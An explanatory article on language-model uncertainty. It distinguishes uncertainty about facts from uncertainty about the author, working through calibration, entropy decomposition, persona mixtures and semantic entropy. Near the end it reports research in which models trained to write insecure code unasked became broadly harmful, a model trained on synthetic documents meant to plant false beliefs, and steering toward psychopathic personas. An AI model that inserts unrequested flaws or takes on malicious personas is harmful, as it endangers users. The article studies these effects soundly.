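# Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about who is writing, in language models

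## What a language model's probabilities are about

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Suppose a model receives the words "The capital of Australia is" and assigns 70% to "Canberra" and 30% to "Sydney". (The numbers are invented, and a real model would also assign a little probability to "Melbourne", "a" and thousands of other continuations.) Canberra is the capital, but Sydney is bigger and better known, and many people get the question wrong.

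The 70% could be the model's degree of confidence that Canberra is the capital, given incomplete evidence from training. It could also be an estimate that 70% of people who write this sentence finish it correctly and the rest make the common mistake of writing Sydney. In that case, the model might have enough information to identify the capital and still put 30% on Sydney, because it cannot tell from five words whether a geographer or a careless tourist is writing. Here, world uncertainty means spread in the probabilities that comes from not knowing the fact, and author uncertainty means spread that comes from not knowing who is writing.

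A model's probability for an answer looks the same whether it reflects uncertainty about the fact or uncertainty about who is writing. Someone who mistakes uncertainty about the writer for doubt about the fact will distrust an answer that the model could have given with near certainty.

### How a model comes by its probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines a language model as a conditional distribution $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far and $w_{n+1}$ is the next token. To generate text by sampling, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, gets a new distribution from the model and draws again. At "temperature 1" the program draws with the model's unmodified probabilities,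 so the Australia prompt produces "Sydney" in about three runs out of ten. Under greedy decoding the program always takes the most likely token, so "Sydney" never appears.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to lower the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. If a model puts 70% on "Canberra" and 30% on "Sydney", its loss is 0.51 bits when the text continues with "Canberra" and 1.74 bits when it continues with "Sydney".

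Now suppose that the sentence turns up many times in the training text, 70% of the time with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that puts $q$ on "Canberra" and the rest on "Sydney" pays on average

$$L(q) = -0.7 \log_2 q - 0.3 \log_2 (1-q).$$

The derivative is zero where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.7$. The average loss there is 0.88 bits, compared with 1.00 at $q = 0.5$, 1.10 at $q = 0.9$, and 2.00 at $q = 0.99$. So a model that put 99% on the true capital would have more than twice the average loss of one that matched the writers' error rate.

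Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines as a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by quoting the distribution she believes. Such a rule encourages honesty about whatever event it scores. A weather forecaster may be scored on whether it rains, but a language model is scored on the next token, which a person chose to write, so log loss rewards the truth about Australia only to the extent that writers get Australia right.

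The minimum of 0.88 bits is also the entropy of the 70/30 split. Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 0.7 \times 0.515 + 0.3 \times 1.737 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}.$$

Entropy is 0 when one continuation has all the probability and 1 bit when two continuations share it equally. It depends only on the probabilities, so a model that had never learned the capital and a model that could not identify the author would both have an entropy of 0.88 bits if they assigned the same probabilities.

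The argument for $q = 0.7$ concerns the average loss over fresh text from the same source. On a finite training set, a network can sometimes lower its loss by becoming overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found this in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Once a large network got nearly all its training images right, it could reduce the loss further by raising its confidence. A 110-layer network ended up with average confidence well above its accuracy on a standard set of images in 100 classes. Log loss gives a model an incentive to match the frequencies, but one has to measure whether a particular model does.

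### Base models and the Assistant

A base model is a network that has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may add more questions, as an exam paper would. To get answers reliably, a developer can write the prompt as a dialogue between a user and a helpful character, the Assistant, and let the model continue the Assistant's part. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early version of this from 2021, in which fourteen sample conversations preceded the user's request. The model is still only predicting text, but the prompt has changed which text is likely.

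Commercial developers then change the parameters again, using demonstrations of good replies, people's preferences between replies, or rewards for correct ones. This is called post-training, and nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters that a base model can produce. The log-loss argument for interpreting a model's probabilities applies to pretraining. Rewarding a model for replies that a grader likes does not train it to match its probabilities to the proportions found in human text, so after post-training a 70% may no longer estimate the behaviour of any population of writers.

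### Calibration and how to measure it

A forecaster is calibrated if things happen as often as the forecasts imply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, take their illustration from the statistician A. P. Dawid: among the days on which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70%. For a system that produces an answer $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$ when the correct answer is $Y$, Guo and colleagues write the condition as

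$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

No single answer can satisfy or violate this. It takes a batch of answers, grouped by confidence. Here is a small invented batch of twenty:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that are correct against the model's confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. This batch gives one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one below it, at (0.9, 0.7), so the model is overconfident when it is most sure. The diagram does not show how many answers each point is based on, and a point far off the diagonal may come from only a handful.

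Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big| = \tfrac{10}{20} \times 0 + \tfrac{10}{20} \times 0.2 = 0.10.$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of answers, $n$ is the total number of answers across all groups, "acc" is the share of the group's answers that are right, and "conf" is the group's average confidence. Confidences take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, for example ten of equal width. The result depends somewhat on how they draw the bins.

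The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the twenty answers that is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2 + 7 \times 0.1^2 + 3 \times 0.9^2}{20} = \frac{4.90}{20} = 0.245.$$

Lower scores are better, and a model that put 50% on every answer would get 0.25, so this one is barely better than that. The Brier score can also distinguish between models that have the same ECE. Suppose two other models each get 13 of the 20 right. One has 65% confidence in every answer. The other has 100% confidence in ten answers, all of them right, and 30% in the remaining ten, of which three are right. Both have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.23 and 0.105. The second model scores better because its forecasts are sharper, which is Gneiting and Raftery's word for concentrating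 probability more.

In Guo and colleagues' image tests, predictions could be checked only against the correct label. A language model's probabilities can be checked against either real text or the facts. A model is calibrated to text if the continuations it gives probability $p$ occur in real text a fraction $p$ of the time. It is calibrated to fact if the answers it gives probability $p$ are true a fraction $p$ of the time.

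A model can be well calibrated to text but poorly calibrated to the facts. If 70% of writers correctly answer each of a hundred questions like the one about Australia, and 30% repeat the same mistake, a model that reproduces those proportions is perfectly calibrated to text. Its most probable answer is always right but gets only 70% confidence, so its ECE against the facts is 0.30. If 70% of writers hold the misconception instead, the model's most probable answer is always wrong and its ECE against the facts is 0.70, yet its log loss on the text is still as low as it can be. Such questions exist. Kalai and colleagues list factual errors in the training text, including conspiracy theories, as one source of the false statements that base models produce.

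On other questions, calibration to text and calibration to fact coincide. Suppose every writer answers a hundred obscure questions correctly, but a model has learned only part of the relevant information. If the model puts 70% on its top answer each time and is right on 70 of them, it is calibrated to both, because the answer writers give is always the correct one.

### Where the distinction came from

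*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is an early statement that a language model's probabilities might be about something other than the facts. It objects that the log-probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) express uncertainty over tokens, not claims. Someone who calls a vaccine "likely" to be effective is expressing confidence about the vaccine, whereas a model's probability attaches to a string of letters. For example, a model might be certain that Australia's capital is Canberra but divide its probability equally among "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Canberra, of course" and "The capital is Canberra". Each wording then gets 25%, far below the model's confidence in the claim. The four probabilities can be added up, but a complicated claim has too many possible paraphrases to list. Lin, Hilton and Evans instead trained GPT-3 to state a confidence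 alongside its answer, as a percentage or a word.

That objection is about wording, a third source of spread besides the fact and the author, and for short answers it has a fairly good fix. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to the same question, have another model reduce each one to a short standard form, and take the share of the most common meaning as the semantic confidence. All four wordings of "Canberra" then count as one answer. The procedure doesn't separate uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about the author, though. If seven samples in ten say Canberra and three say Sydney, the semantic confidence is 70%, which could reflect either kind. Lin and colleagues touched on the author problem when they remarked in passing that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing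 that person's beliefs.

The idea that a base model imitates many authors took shape in the same year. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrated it with a toy encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-types believed one set of propositions, B-types believed another, and the third type believed both sets, despite the contradictions between them. Each article had one author and consisted of ten propositions that the author believed. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type, and 36% only with an author who believed everything, close to the third that each type had contributed. The network had also learned to identify the author's type while processing an article. A simple linear classifier recovered the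 type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

The articles therefore contradicted one another, though most were internally consistent, and predicting an article well required working out who had written it. Andreas concluded that we should not expect a model trained on writers who disagree to hold, as a whole, any belief about a proposition; the beliefs belong to the writers it is modelling. The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the only thing to learn about the propositions in the toy encyclopedia was who believed them. Real text also records a world that its writers share. As Marks and colleagues point out, predicting the worked solution to 347 × 28 takes multiplication, whatever sort of person is writing.

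Also in 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus introduced the terms simulator, for the model, and simulacra, for the characters it produces. Shanahan and colleagues adopted these terms the next year and illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has agreed to "think of an object" gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the user asks for the final reveal a second time, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues likewise describe the chatbot's character as a distribution over possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They leave open whether anything inside the network explicitly represents those characters. Author uncertainty does not depend on the answer, since it concerns how the prediction would change if the text revealed more about its author.

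## Uncertainty about the author and uncertainty about the fact, defined

Both kinds of uncertainty fit into one formula. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a possible continuation, $a$ a possible author, and $w$ a possible state of the world, such as one where Canberra is the capital of Australia or one where Sydney is. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a,w} P(a,w \mid x)\, P(y \mid a,w,x).$$

The first factor is the weight on a pairing of author and world, given the prompt. The second is the chance that this author, in that world, would continue with $y$. The model's prediction is the average over all pairings. Author uncertainty comes from weight on several authors who would write different things, and world uncertainty comes from weight on several states of the world in which the same author would write different things.

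The author $a$ is a rule that takes the state of the world $w$ and returns probabilities for text. An expert's rule is to name whichever city is the capital, and a careless tourist's is to write "Sydney" in every world. Fixing $a$ must leave the fact open, or the two kinds of uncertainty can't be separated. If an expert who believes the capital is Canberra and an expert who believes it is Sydney counted as different authors, fixing the author would also fix the answer, and all uncertainty about the capital would become uncertainty about who is writing. Andreas defines the writer differently. In his sketch of how people produce text, a population supplies a writer who already has beliefs and desires, the writer forms an intention, and the intention leads to the words. That suits his question of whether a model can represent a writer's beliefs, but his sketch has no separate variable $w$.

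Versions of the formula with a single hidden variable are common. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that a model has to infer a hidden "concept" behind a whole document to continue it coherently. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, writes the probability of a string as $\sum_\phi w_\phi\, p_\phi(y)$, with one component for each author's writing style. *R$^2$A* (2026) integrates over personas, which are characters whose way of writing and thinking a model can reproduce, and calls the two factors in the integral persona selection and persona realization. None of these versions has a separate term for uncertainty about the facts.

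### How a prompt shifts the weights

When a sentence $s$ joins the prompt, an ideal predictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$P(a,w \mid x,s) \propto P(a,w \mid x)\, P(s \mid a,w,x).$$

Each pairing gains or loses weight according to how likely that author, in that world, was to write $s$. Take the Australia prompt again, with 70% of the weight on informed writers and 30% on writers who think the capital is Sydney. Suppose the text before the prompt begins "All I know about Australia is the Opera House", and misinformed writers are four times as likely as informed ones to write that. Odds of 7 to 3 in favour of an informed writer become 7 to 12, and the probability of "Canberra" drops to 37%. If the next sentence is "But I have taught geography for twenty years", and informed writers are ten times as likely to write it, the odds become 70 to 12 and the probability rises to 85%. On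 a logarithmic scale, each piece of evidence is added to the starting odds, so the final log odds in bits are 1.22 − 2 + 3.32 = 2.54.

A few words can be enough to identify a source. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, an essay critical of janus's vocabulary, the test prompt is a New York dateline followed by a report of Senator John McCain bartending at a seedy nightclub. Judging by a few quick samples, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 gave about a 90% probability that the text came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. It remained uncertain which of the paper's writers wrote it, and in what year. The essay also questions whether a model could hold a probability for every individual writer, rather than just for a few prolific ones and some recognisable publications. So the authors in the formula are mostly kinds of source.

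During sampling, the model's own output also shifts the weights on possible authors. Andreas imagines a model partway through a sentence about the best evidence on rutabagas. If it samples the word "sentient", it has to continue as someone who believes rutabagas are sentient, however rare such people are in the training text.

Evidence about the author can also depend on evidence about the world, so the formula has one joint weight $P(a,w \mid x)$ instead of two separate ones. For example, a surprising claim on a page could be true and come from a reliable writer, or false and come from a mistaken one. Learning what sort of writer it was would then greatly reduce the uncertainty about whether the claim is true.

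### Three cases with the same 70/30 split

The next three cases use invented numbers. In each, a question has two possible answers, and the model assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30%.

In case A, the Australian example, the model gives weight only to states of the world where Canberra is the capital, and 70% of likely authors write the true answer. The spread in its predictions comes entirely from the tourists among those authors.

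In case B, the author is certainly a reliable expert, and the model's uncertainty is about the fact. Suppose a gazetteer is about to name the seat of a small rural district that the training text mentioned only a couple of times. The model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two candidate towns. The expert will write the right one, so the split reflects uncertainty about which town is the seat.

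In case C, the model puts all its weight on worlds where a popular answer is false, but 70% of likely authors write that answer anyway. For example, the question might be whether the naked eye can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. The true answer is no, but the model gives it a probability of only 30% because only 30% of likely authors would write it.

The entropy is 0.88 bits every time. Now add to the prompt that a careful reference editor is writing.

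| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the likelier state of the world | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Weight on authors who write the truth | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| Probability of the true answer | 70% | 70% or 30% | 30% |
| The same with the editor in the prompt | about 100% | 70% or 30% | about 100% |
| Entropy with the editor in the prompt | about 0 | 0.88 bits | about 0 |

In case B, the model assigns the true answer a probability of 70% if it favors the right answer and 30% if it favors the wrong one. A model calibrated to fact favors the right answer on 70% of such questions. The editor makes no difference in this case, because the model was already predicting a reliable writer. Another line about the district would help.

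The "about 100%" in the other two cases assumes strong evidence. For the true answer to reach 99%, a truthful author must be 42 times as likely as a mistaken one to write the added sentence in case A, and 231 times as likely in case C, where truthful authors start with less weight. A bare claim to be careful may be much weaker evidence than that, since careless people make it too. *SoK* cites a result that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make a model behave like any single component of the mixture.

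Many questions resemble case C. Lin, Hilton and Evans compiled TruthfulQA (2022), a set of questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports that the share of truthful answers was roughly 38% with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. It rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had deliberated carefully, and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. None of the prompts contained information about the facts in the test, so the change is hard to attribute to anything but the implied author. The 42% of answers that stayed wrong with the professor prompt are harder to classify. Andreas attributes these to gaps in the model's factual knowledge and in its ability to relate facts to a writer's goals. Some could also still be case C, if mentioning a professor was too weak a signal to outweigh a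 very common error.

### Splitting the entropy

The chain rule of information theory divides the entropy between the author, the fact and a remainder:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;W \mid A) + H(Y \mid A,W),$$

with every term conditional on the prompt $x$. The mutual information $I(Y;A)$ is $H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$, the average drop in the entropy of the answer on learning who the author is. The next term, $I(Y;W \mid A)$, is $H(Y \mid A) - H(Y \mid A,W)$, the further drop on learning the fact as well. When the three terms are added, everything cancels except $H(Y)$.

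In case B the author is known from the start, so $I(Y;A)$ is zero and all 0.88 bits are uncertainty about the fact. In cases A and C all 0.88 bits are uncertainty about the author. The split therefore distinguishes B from the other two cases but not A from C, because entropy is the same whether the majority of authors are right or wrong.

The remainder is zero in all three cases because each author has only one thing to write. If an author picked at random among four ways of writing "Canberra", the remainder would be $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Grouping the answers by meaning would remove those two bits.

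Most prompts involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the model puts half its weight on experts, who write the truth, and half on repeaters, who write the popular answer whether or not it is true, and gives the popular answer a 40% chance of being true. The popular answer then gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 70%, and the entropy is 0.881 bits again. Learning that the author is a repeater leaves no entropy, and learning that the author is an expert leaves a 40/60 split, which is 0.971 bits. The average of the two is 0.485 bits, so uncertainty about the author accounts for 0.881 − 0.485 = 0.396 bits and uncertainty about the fact for the remaining 0.485.

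But one could equally well learn the fact first:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;W) + I(Y;A \mid W) + H(Y \mid A,W).$$

If the popular answer is true, experts and repeaters both write it, and no entropy is left. There is a 60% chance that it is false, in which case they disagree and one bit is left. The average is 0.600 bits, so now the fact accounts for 0.281 bits and the author for 0.600. The author's share of the total has risen from 45% to 68%, though the model and the prompt are the same.

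A coin toss is an extreme case. A fair coin has landed, and the author is equally likely to be someone who always reports the result truthfully or someone who always reports the opposite. The model gives "heads" a probability of 50%, so its prediction has one bit of entropy. Learning whether the author is truthful leaves the prediction at 50/50, because the coin could have landed either way. So $I(Y;A) = 0$ and $I(Y;W \mid A) = 1$, which attributes the whole bit to uncertainty about the world. If we instead start by learning how the coin landed, the prediction also stays at 50/50, because the author may be lying. Then $I(Y;W) = 0$ and $I(Y;A \mid W) = 1$, which attributes the same bit to uncertainty about the author.

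Information that two sources give only jointly is called synergy. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) illustrates it with a circuit of neurons that has the same logic as the lying author. It also explains that subtracting mutual informations cannot isolate what each source contributes alone, what they share and what requires both, because standard information theory has too few equations and a further definition is needed. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) defines shared information as the smallest amount that any one source gives about each possible outcome, averaged over outcomes. By this definition, the coin's bit is entirely synergy. For the experts and repeaters, 0.281 bits are available from either the author or the fact, 0.115 only from the author, none only from the fact, and 0.485 only from both together. Other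 definitions of shared information can give different numbers.

The author-first order is usually more useful, because whoever writes the prompt can describe an author and then wants to know how much uncertainty about the fact is left. But $I(Y;W \mid A)$ is an average over authors. In the example the average is 0.485 bits, but a user who asks for the expert is left with 0.971 bits.

### Mistaken characters, unsure authors and questions of taste

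A character in a novel might say that water boils at 50°C. Marks and colleagues list three explanations for such a line. The novelist may know that the true figure is 100°C and have meant the character to be wrong, may have believed the false figure too, or may have used the number for some other purpose, such as a coded message to readers. Under the first explanation, a model could predict the false sentence with near certainty even though only the character is mistaken. The formula can cover this case if $a$ stands for both the writer and whoever is speaking at that point in the text. Uncertainty about whether the character or the narrator is speaking then counts as author uncertainty.

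In one of Andreas's examples, the narrator does take over from the character. A version of GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, Pat predicted that the two would fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as new to the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and in the next sentence the model, writing as the narrator, explained why this was incorrect. A reader who checked only Pat's prediction would have underestimated the model's ability to answer correctly.

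An author may also be unsure. Suppose the model knows the capital of Australia and knows that the writer is a student who will guess, with a 70% chance of writing "Canberra" and a 30% chance of writing "Sydney". The entropy is again 0.88 bits. Learning the author or the fact doesn't lower it, so all of it goes into the remainder $H(Y \mid A,W)$. The remainder can thus contain more than differences in wording, and grouping answers by meaning would not remove the uncertainty from the student's guess.

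If the same student writes "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain", and the model assigns probability 1 to every word, the entropy is zero. Low entropy therefore does not mean that the author is confident. Andreas accounts for uncertain writers by treating a belief as a distribution over states of the world.

On a question of taste, such as whether a film is good, there may be no fact for $W$ to stand for. $I(Y;W \mid A)$ is then zero, and the spread comes from not knowing who the critic is and what mood they are in. The model can still be calibrated to text, for example by giving "good" a probability of 70% when 70% of reviews call the film good, but calibration to fact isn't defined. Whether most critics like the film does have a true answer, and a model could be unsure of it even if it knew everything about the person writing.

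Product reviews come close to this case, and Andreas uses them as a real counterpart to his toy encyclopedia because they contradict one another but each is usually coherent. He describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activation of a single neuron predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of generated reviews. The network had picked up the reviewer's attitude, which belongs to $A$. Reviews also contain facts, such as whether a pair of trousers tore in the first week, but that fact is only about the reviewer's own pair.

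### Does the mixture explain anything?

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still object that it explains very little, because any distribution can be written as a mixture. Given a 70/30 prediction, one can invent an author who always writes "Canberra" and another who always writes "Sydney", and weight them 70 and 30. For an entire model, one can invent an author for every possible complete text, who writes only that text, and weight each author by the text's probability. This mixture reproduces all of the model's predictions for every prompt. It also follows Bayes' rule, since a longer prompt eliminates the authors whose texts don't match. The same construction works for a model that has learned nothing about people. On this view, saying that a model gave an answer because it was simulating somebody who would give that answer only restates that it gave the answer.

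The objection is correct about mixtures in general, but it assumes we can invent authors after seeing the predictions. A mixture of a few authors whose habits stay the same across questions rules out some combinations of answers. Take two questions like case A, with the same pool of authors, 70% of whom know both answers and 30% of whom get both wrong. The model should give 70% probability to two right answers, 30% to two wrong ones and none to one of each. If the first answer is right, the probability that the second is right should rise to 100%. Now take two unrelated questions like case B. The model should give 49% to its preferred answer on both, 42% to its preferred answer on exactly one and 9% to neither, and the first answer should leave the second at 70/30. Each question on its own has a 70/30 split in both cases. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck,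 Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the same point more generally, that sampled sequences determine the distribution over the hidden variable but predictions of a single next observation do not.

By de Finetti's theorem, if the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its observations, as with patients' results in a drug trial, then under mild conditions a model of that sequence is equivalent to a mixture in which each hidden state produces the observations independently. Such a model must have the martingale property, which means that if it fills in missing patients' results by sampling from its own predictions, its forecast for the next patient should not change on average. Falck and colleagues tested this on artificial data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short sequences, but over longer ones the forecasts drifted in some settings. This shows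 that a sufficiently specific mixture claim can be false. It doesn't refute the idea of a mixture over essay authors, because those models are old and ordinary prose does depend on order.

One reason to expect failures of this sort is that pretraining scores a model on text that people wrote, which puts little constraint on how the model continues its own text. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* describes a hypothetical model that assigns 1% probability at every step to a symbol found nowhere in the training text. This raises its log loss by only about 0.0145 bits per token, yet 99.996% of its thousand-token samples would contain the symbol, which none of the human authors would ever write.

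The best quantitative support for the mixture comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Their mixture has two components, a target persona and everything else. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, then measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. In their formula, the log odds on the persona are the prior log odds plus the evidence from the examples. The probability should therefore change slowly at first, then shift suddenly, then level off, and they found that it did. Pushing the network's internal activations toward the persona shifted this curve, as a change in the prior odds should. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula at some strengths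 of push and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas.

That is a prediction about new evidence, and the one-author-per-text mixture could not have produced it. It is not a textbook Bayesian update, in which independent examples should carry the same weight on average. The later examples counted for less, and the formula has a fitted exponent to allow for this. A close fit to behaviour also doesn't show that the network contains anything like a list of authors.

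Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evidence that arrives during training. Models trained to put security flaws into code when users hadn't asked for them became harmful in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who writes insecure code unasked is probably malicious or incompetent, while someone who writes it on request may just be doing an exercise, so the two training sets are evidence for different kinds of author. This explanation fits the results well, but Marks and colleagues gave it after the experiments.

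*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (April 2026) reports a more demanding test. It used a post-trained model from Alibaba that received further training on about 20,000 synthetic documents, which stated that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. If the model predicts what its persona would write, it should assert the falsehood when its opening instructions call it Qwen3, but not when they call it Claude. For most of the harmless errors about biochemistry, this pattern appeared to a moderate degree. For errors that could injure a user, such as a false belief about when a toxic gas can form, it was much weaker, and when the documents were in the prompt instead of the training data it didn't appear at all. Even the moderate effect may have occurred because the model took "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part. The researchers had thought a much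 stronger effect was plausible, and they called the result negative.

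## Ways to measure the two separately

Statisticians have long divided uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, so more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the outcome itself, which further learning cannot remove. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with phrases about a Swedish lake. Nearly everyone who writes "Vänern is the largest lake in" continues with "Sweden", so a model that spreads its probability over several continuations lacks a fact. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so even a perfect model would spread its probability over them.

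World uncertainty is epistemic. Author uncertainty can be reduced by reading more of the text, though it resembles aleatoric uncertainty because no amount of training will reveal who is writing a five-word prompt. A sixth word might reveal it. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Why Don't You Know?* about ambiguous questions, which a user can clear up in a sentence. When someone asks for the capital of Australia, differences in what writers would say don't change the correct answer.

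How author uncertainty counts depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, write a model's expected loss as

$$\text{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p),$$

where $p$ is the model's distribution over answers and $p^*$ is the true one. The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the extra loss from predicting $p$ when the truth is $p^*$, and it is the epistemic part. For a model of text, $p^*$ is what writers write. For the user, $p^*$ puts all its probability on the correct answer.

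In all three cases from the previous section, the prediction is 70/30. In case A the model knows the fact but 30% of likely authors get it wrong, in case B the author is reliable and the model doesn't know the fact, and in case C the model knows the fact but 70% of likely authors write a popular falsehood. The epistemic part, in bits, is:

| Target $p^*$ | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
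| What writers write | 0 | 0.51 or 1.74 | 0 |
| The correct answer | 0.51 | 0.51 or 1.74 | 1.74 |

In case B the figure is 0.51 if the model favours the right town and 1.74 if it favours the wrong one. In cases A and C, author uncertainty is aleatoric with the first target and epistemic with the second, even though the model has the fact either way. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division too crude for language models, and these cases are one reason to agree.

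### Grouping samples by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes wording uncertainty. Like semantic confidence, it is computed from sampled answers grouped by meaning, but it uses the entropy over all the groups instead of the largest group's share. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a version in which a second model groups the answers by judging whether one implies another.

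Semantic entropy is 0.88 bits in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish ignorance of the fact from ignorance of the author. Tomov and colleagues proved that no other function of the same probabilities can either. For any prediction over $K$ answers, the writers might really split in the predicted proportions, in which case the epistemic part is zero. They might also all give the answer that the model considers least likely. That answer has a probability of at most $1/K$, so the epistemic part would be at least $\log K$. With a 70/30 prediction, the epistemic part is 0 bits in case A and 1.74 bits in case B when the model favours the wrong answer.

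The same paper explains why semantic entropy had done well in earlier tests, which mostly used questions with a single answer. When $p^*$ puts all the probability on one answer, an entropy of 0.88 bits over two answers means that the model gives neither more than 70%, so the epistemic part is at least 0.51 bits. Low entropy is a weaker guarantee that the epistemic part is small, because a model can be confident and wrong, but a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often.

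To see what happens without that assumption, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions that each have several correct answers, with 468 questions in one set and 2,553 in the other. They estimated $p^*$ by counting how often each answer is stated in English Wikipedia. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. They then scored each method on how well it ranked questions by the size of the epistemic part, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one answer. It scored 0.52 to 0.59 on the smaller new set and 0.57 to 0.67 on the larger.

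However, their target is the text. By this measure, a model that gave Elsa and Anna 50% each would have about 0.09 bits of epistemic uncertainty, even though it would only lack knowledge of how often people mention each sister. The collapse shows that semantic entropy can't separate a model's errors from variation in what people write, but it is weaker evidence about whether semantic entropy can detect missing facts.

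Goloburda and colleagues tested that more directly, by scoring answers as right or wrong. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one that asked for any of several right answers, such as a faction in the English Civil War, and one that left out a detail needed to answer it. Five post-trained models answered the questions, and the researchers used 16 methods to rank the answers by uncertainty. A method scores 1 if discarding the answers it ranks as most uncertain removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. Semantic entropy, one of the 16, averaged 0.59 on the single-answer questions, 0.43 on those with several right answers, and 0.44 when the underspecified questions were mixed with the single-answer ones. All 16 methods scored lower in both of these settings than on the single-answer questions alone.

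The two drops had opposite causes. When a question had several right answers, models that knew the subject gave varied answers across samples, which raised their uncertainty scores. When a question was missing a detail, the models almost never asked for it. They picked one reading and answered consistently, so their uncertainty looked low. Similarly, a model that has settled on one author could give consistent answers even if the prompt fits many authors.

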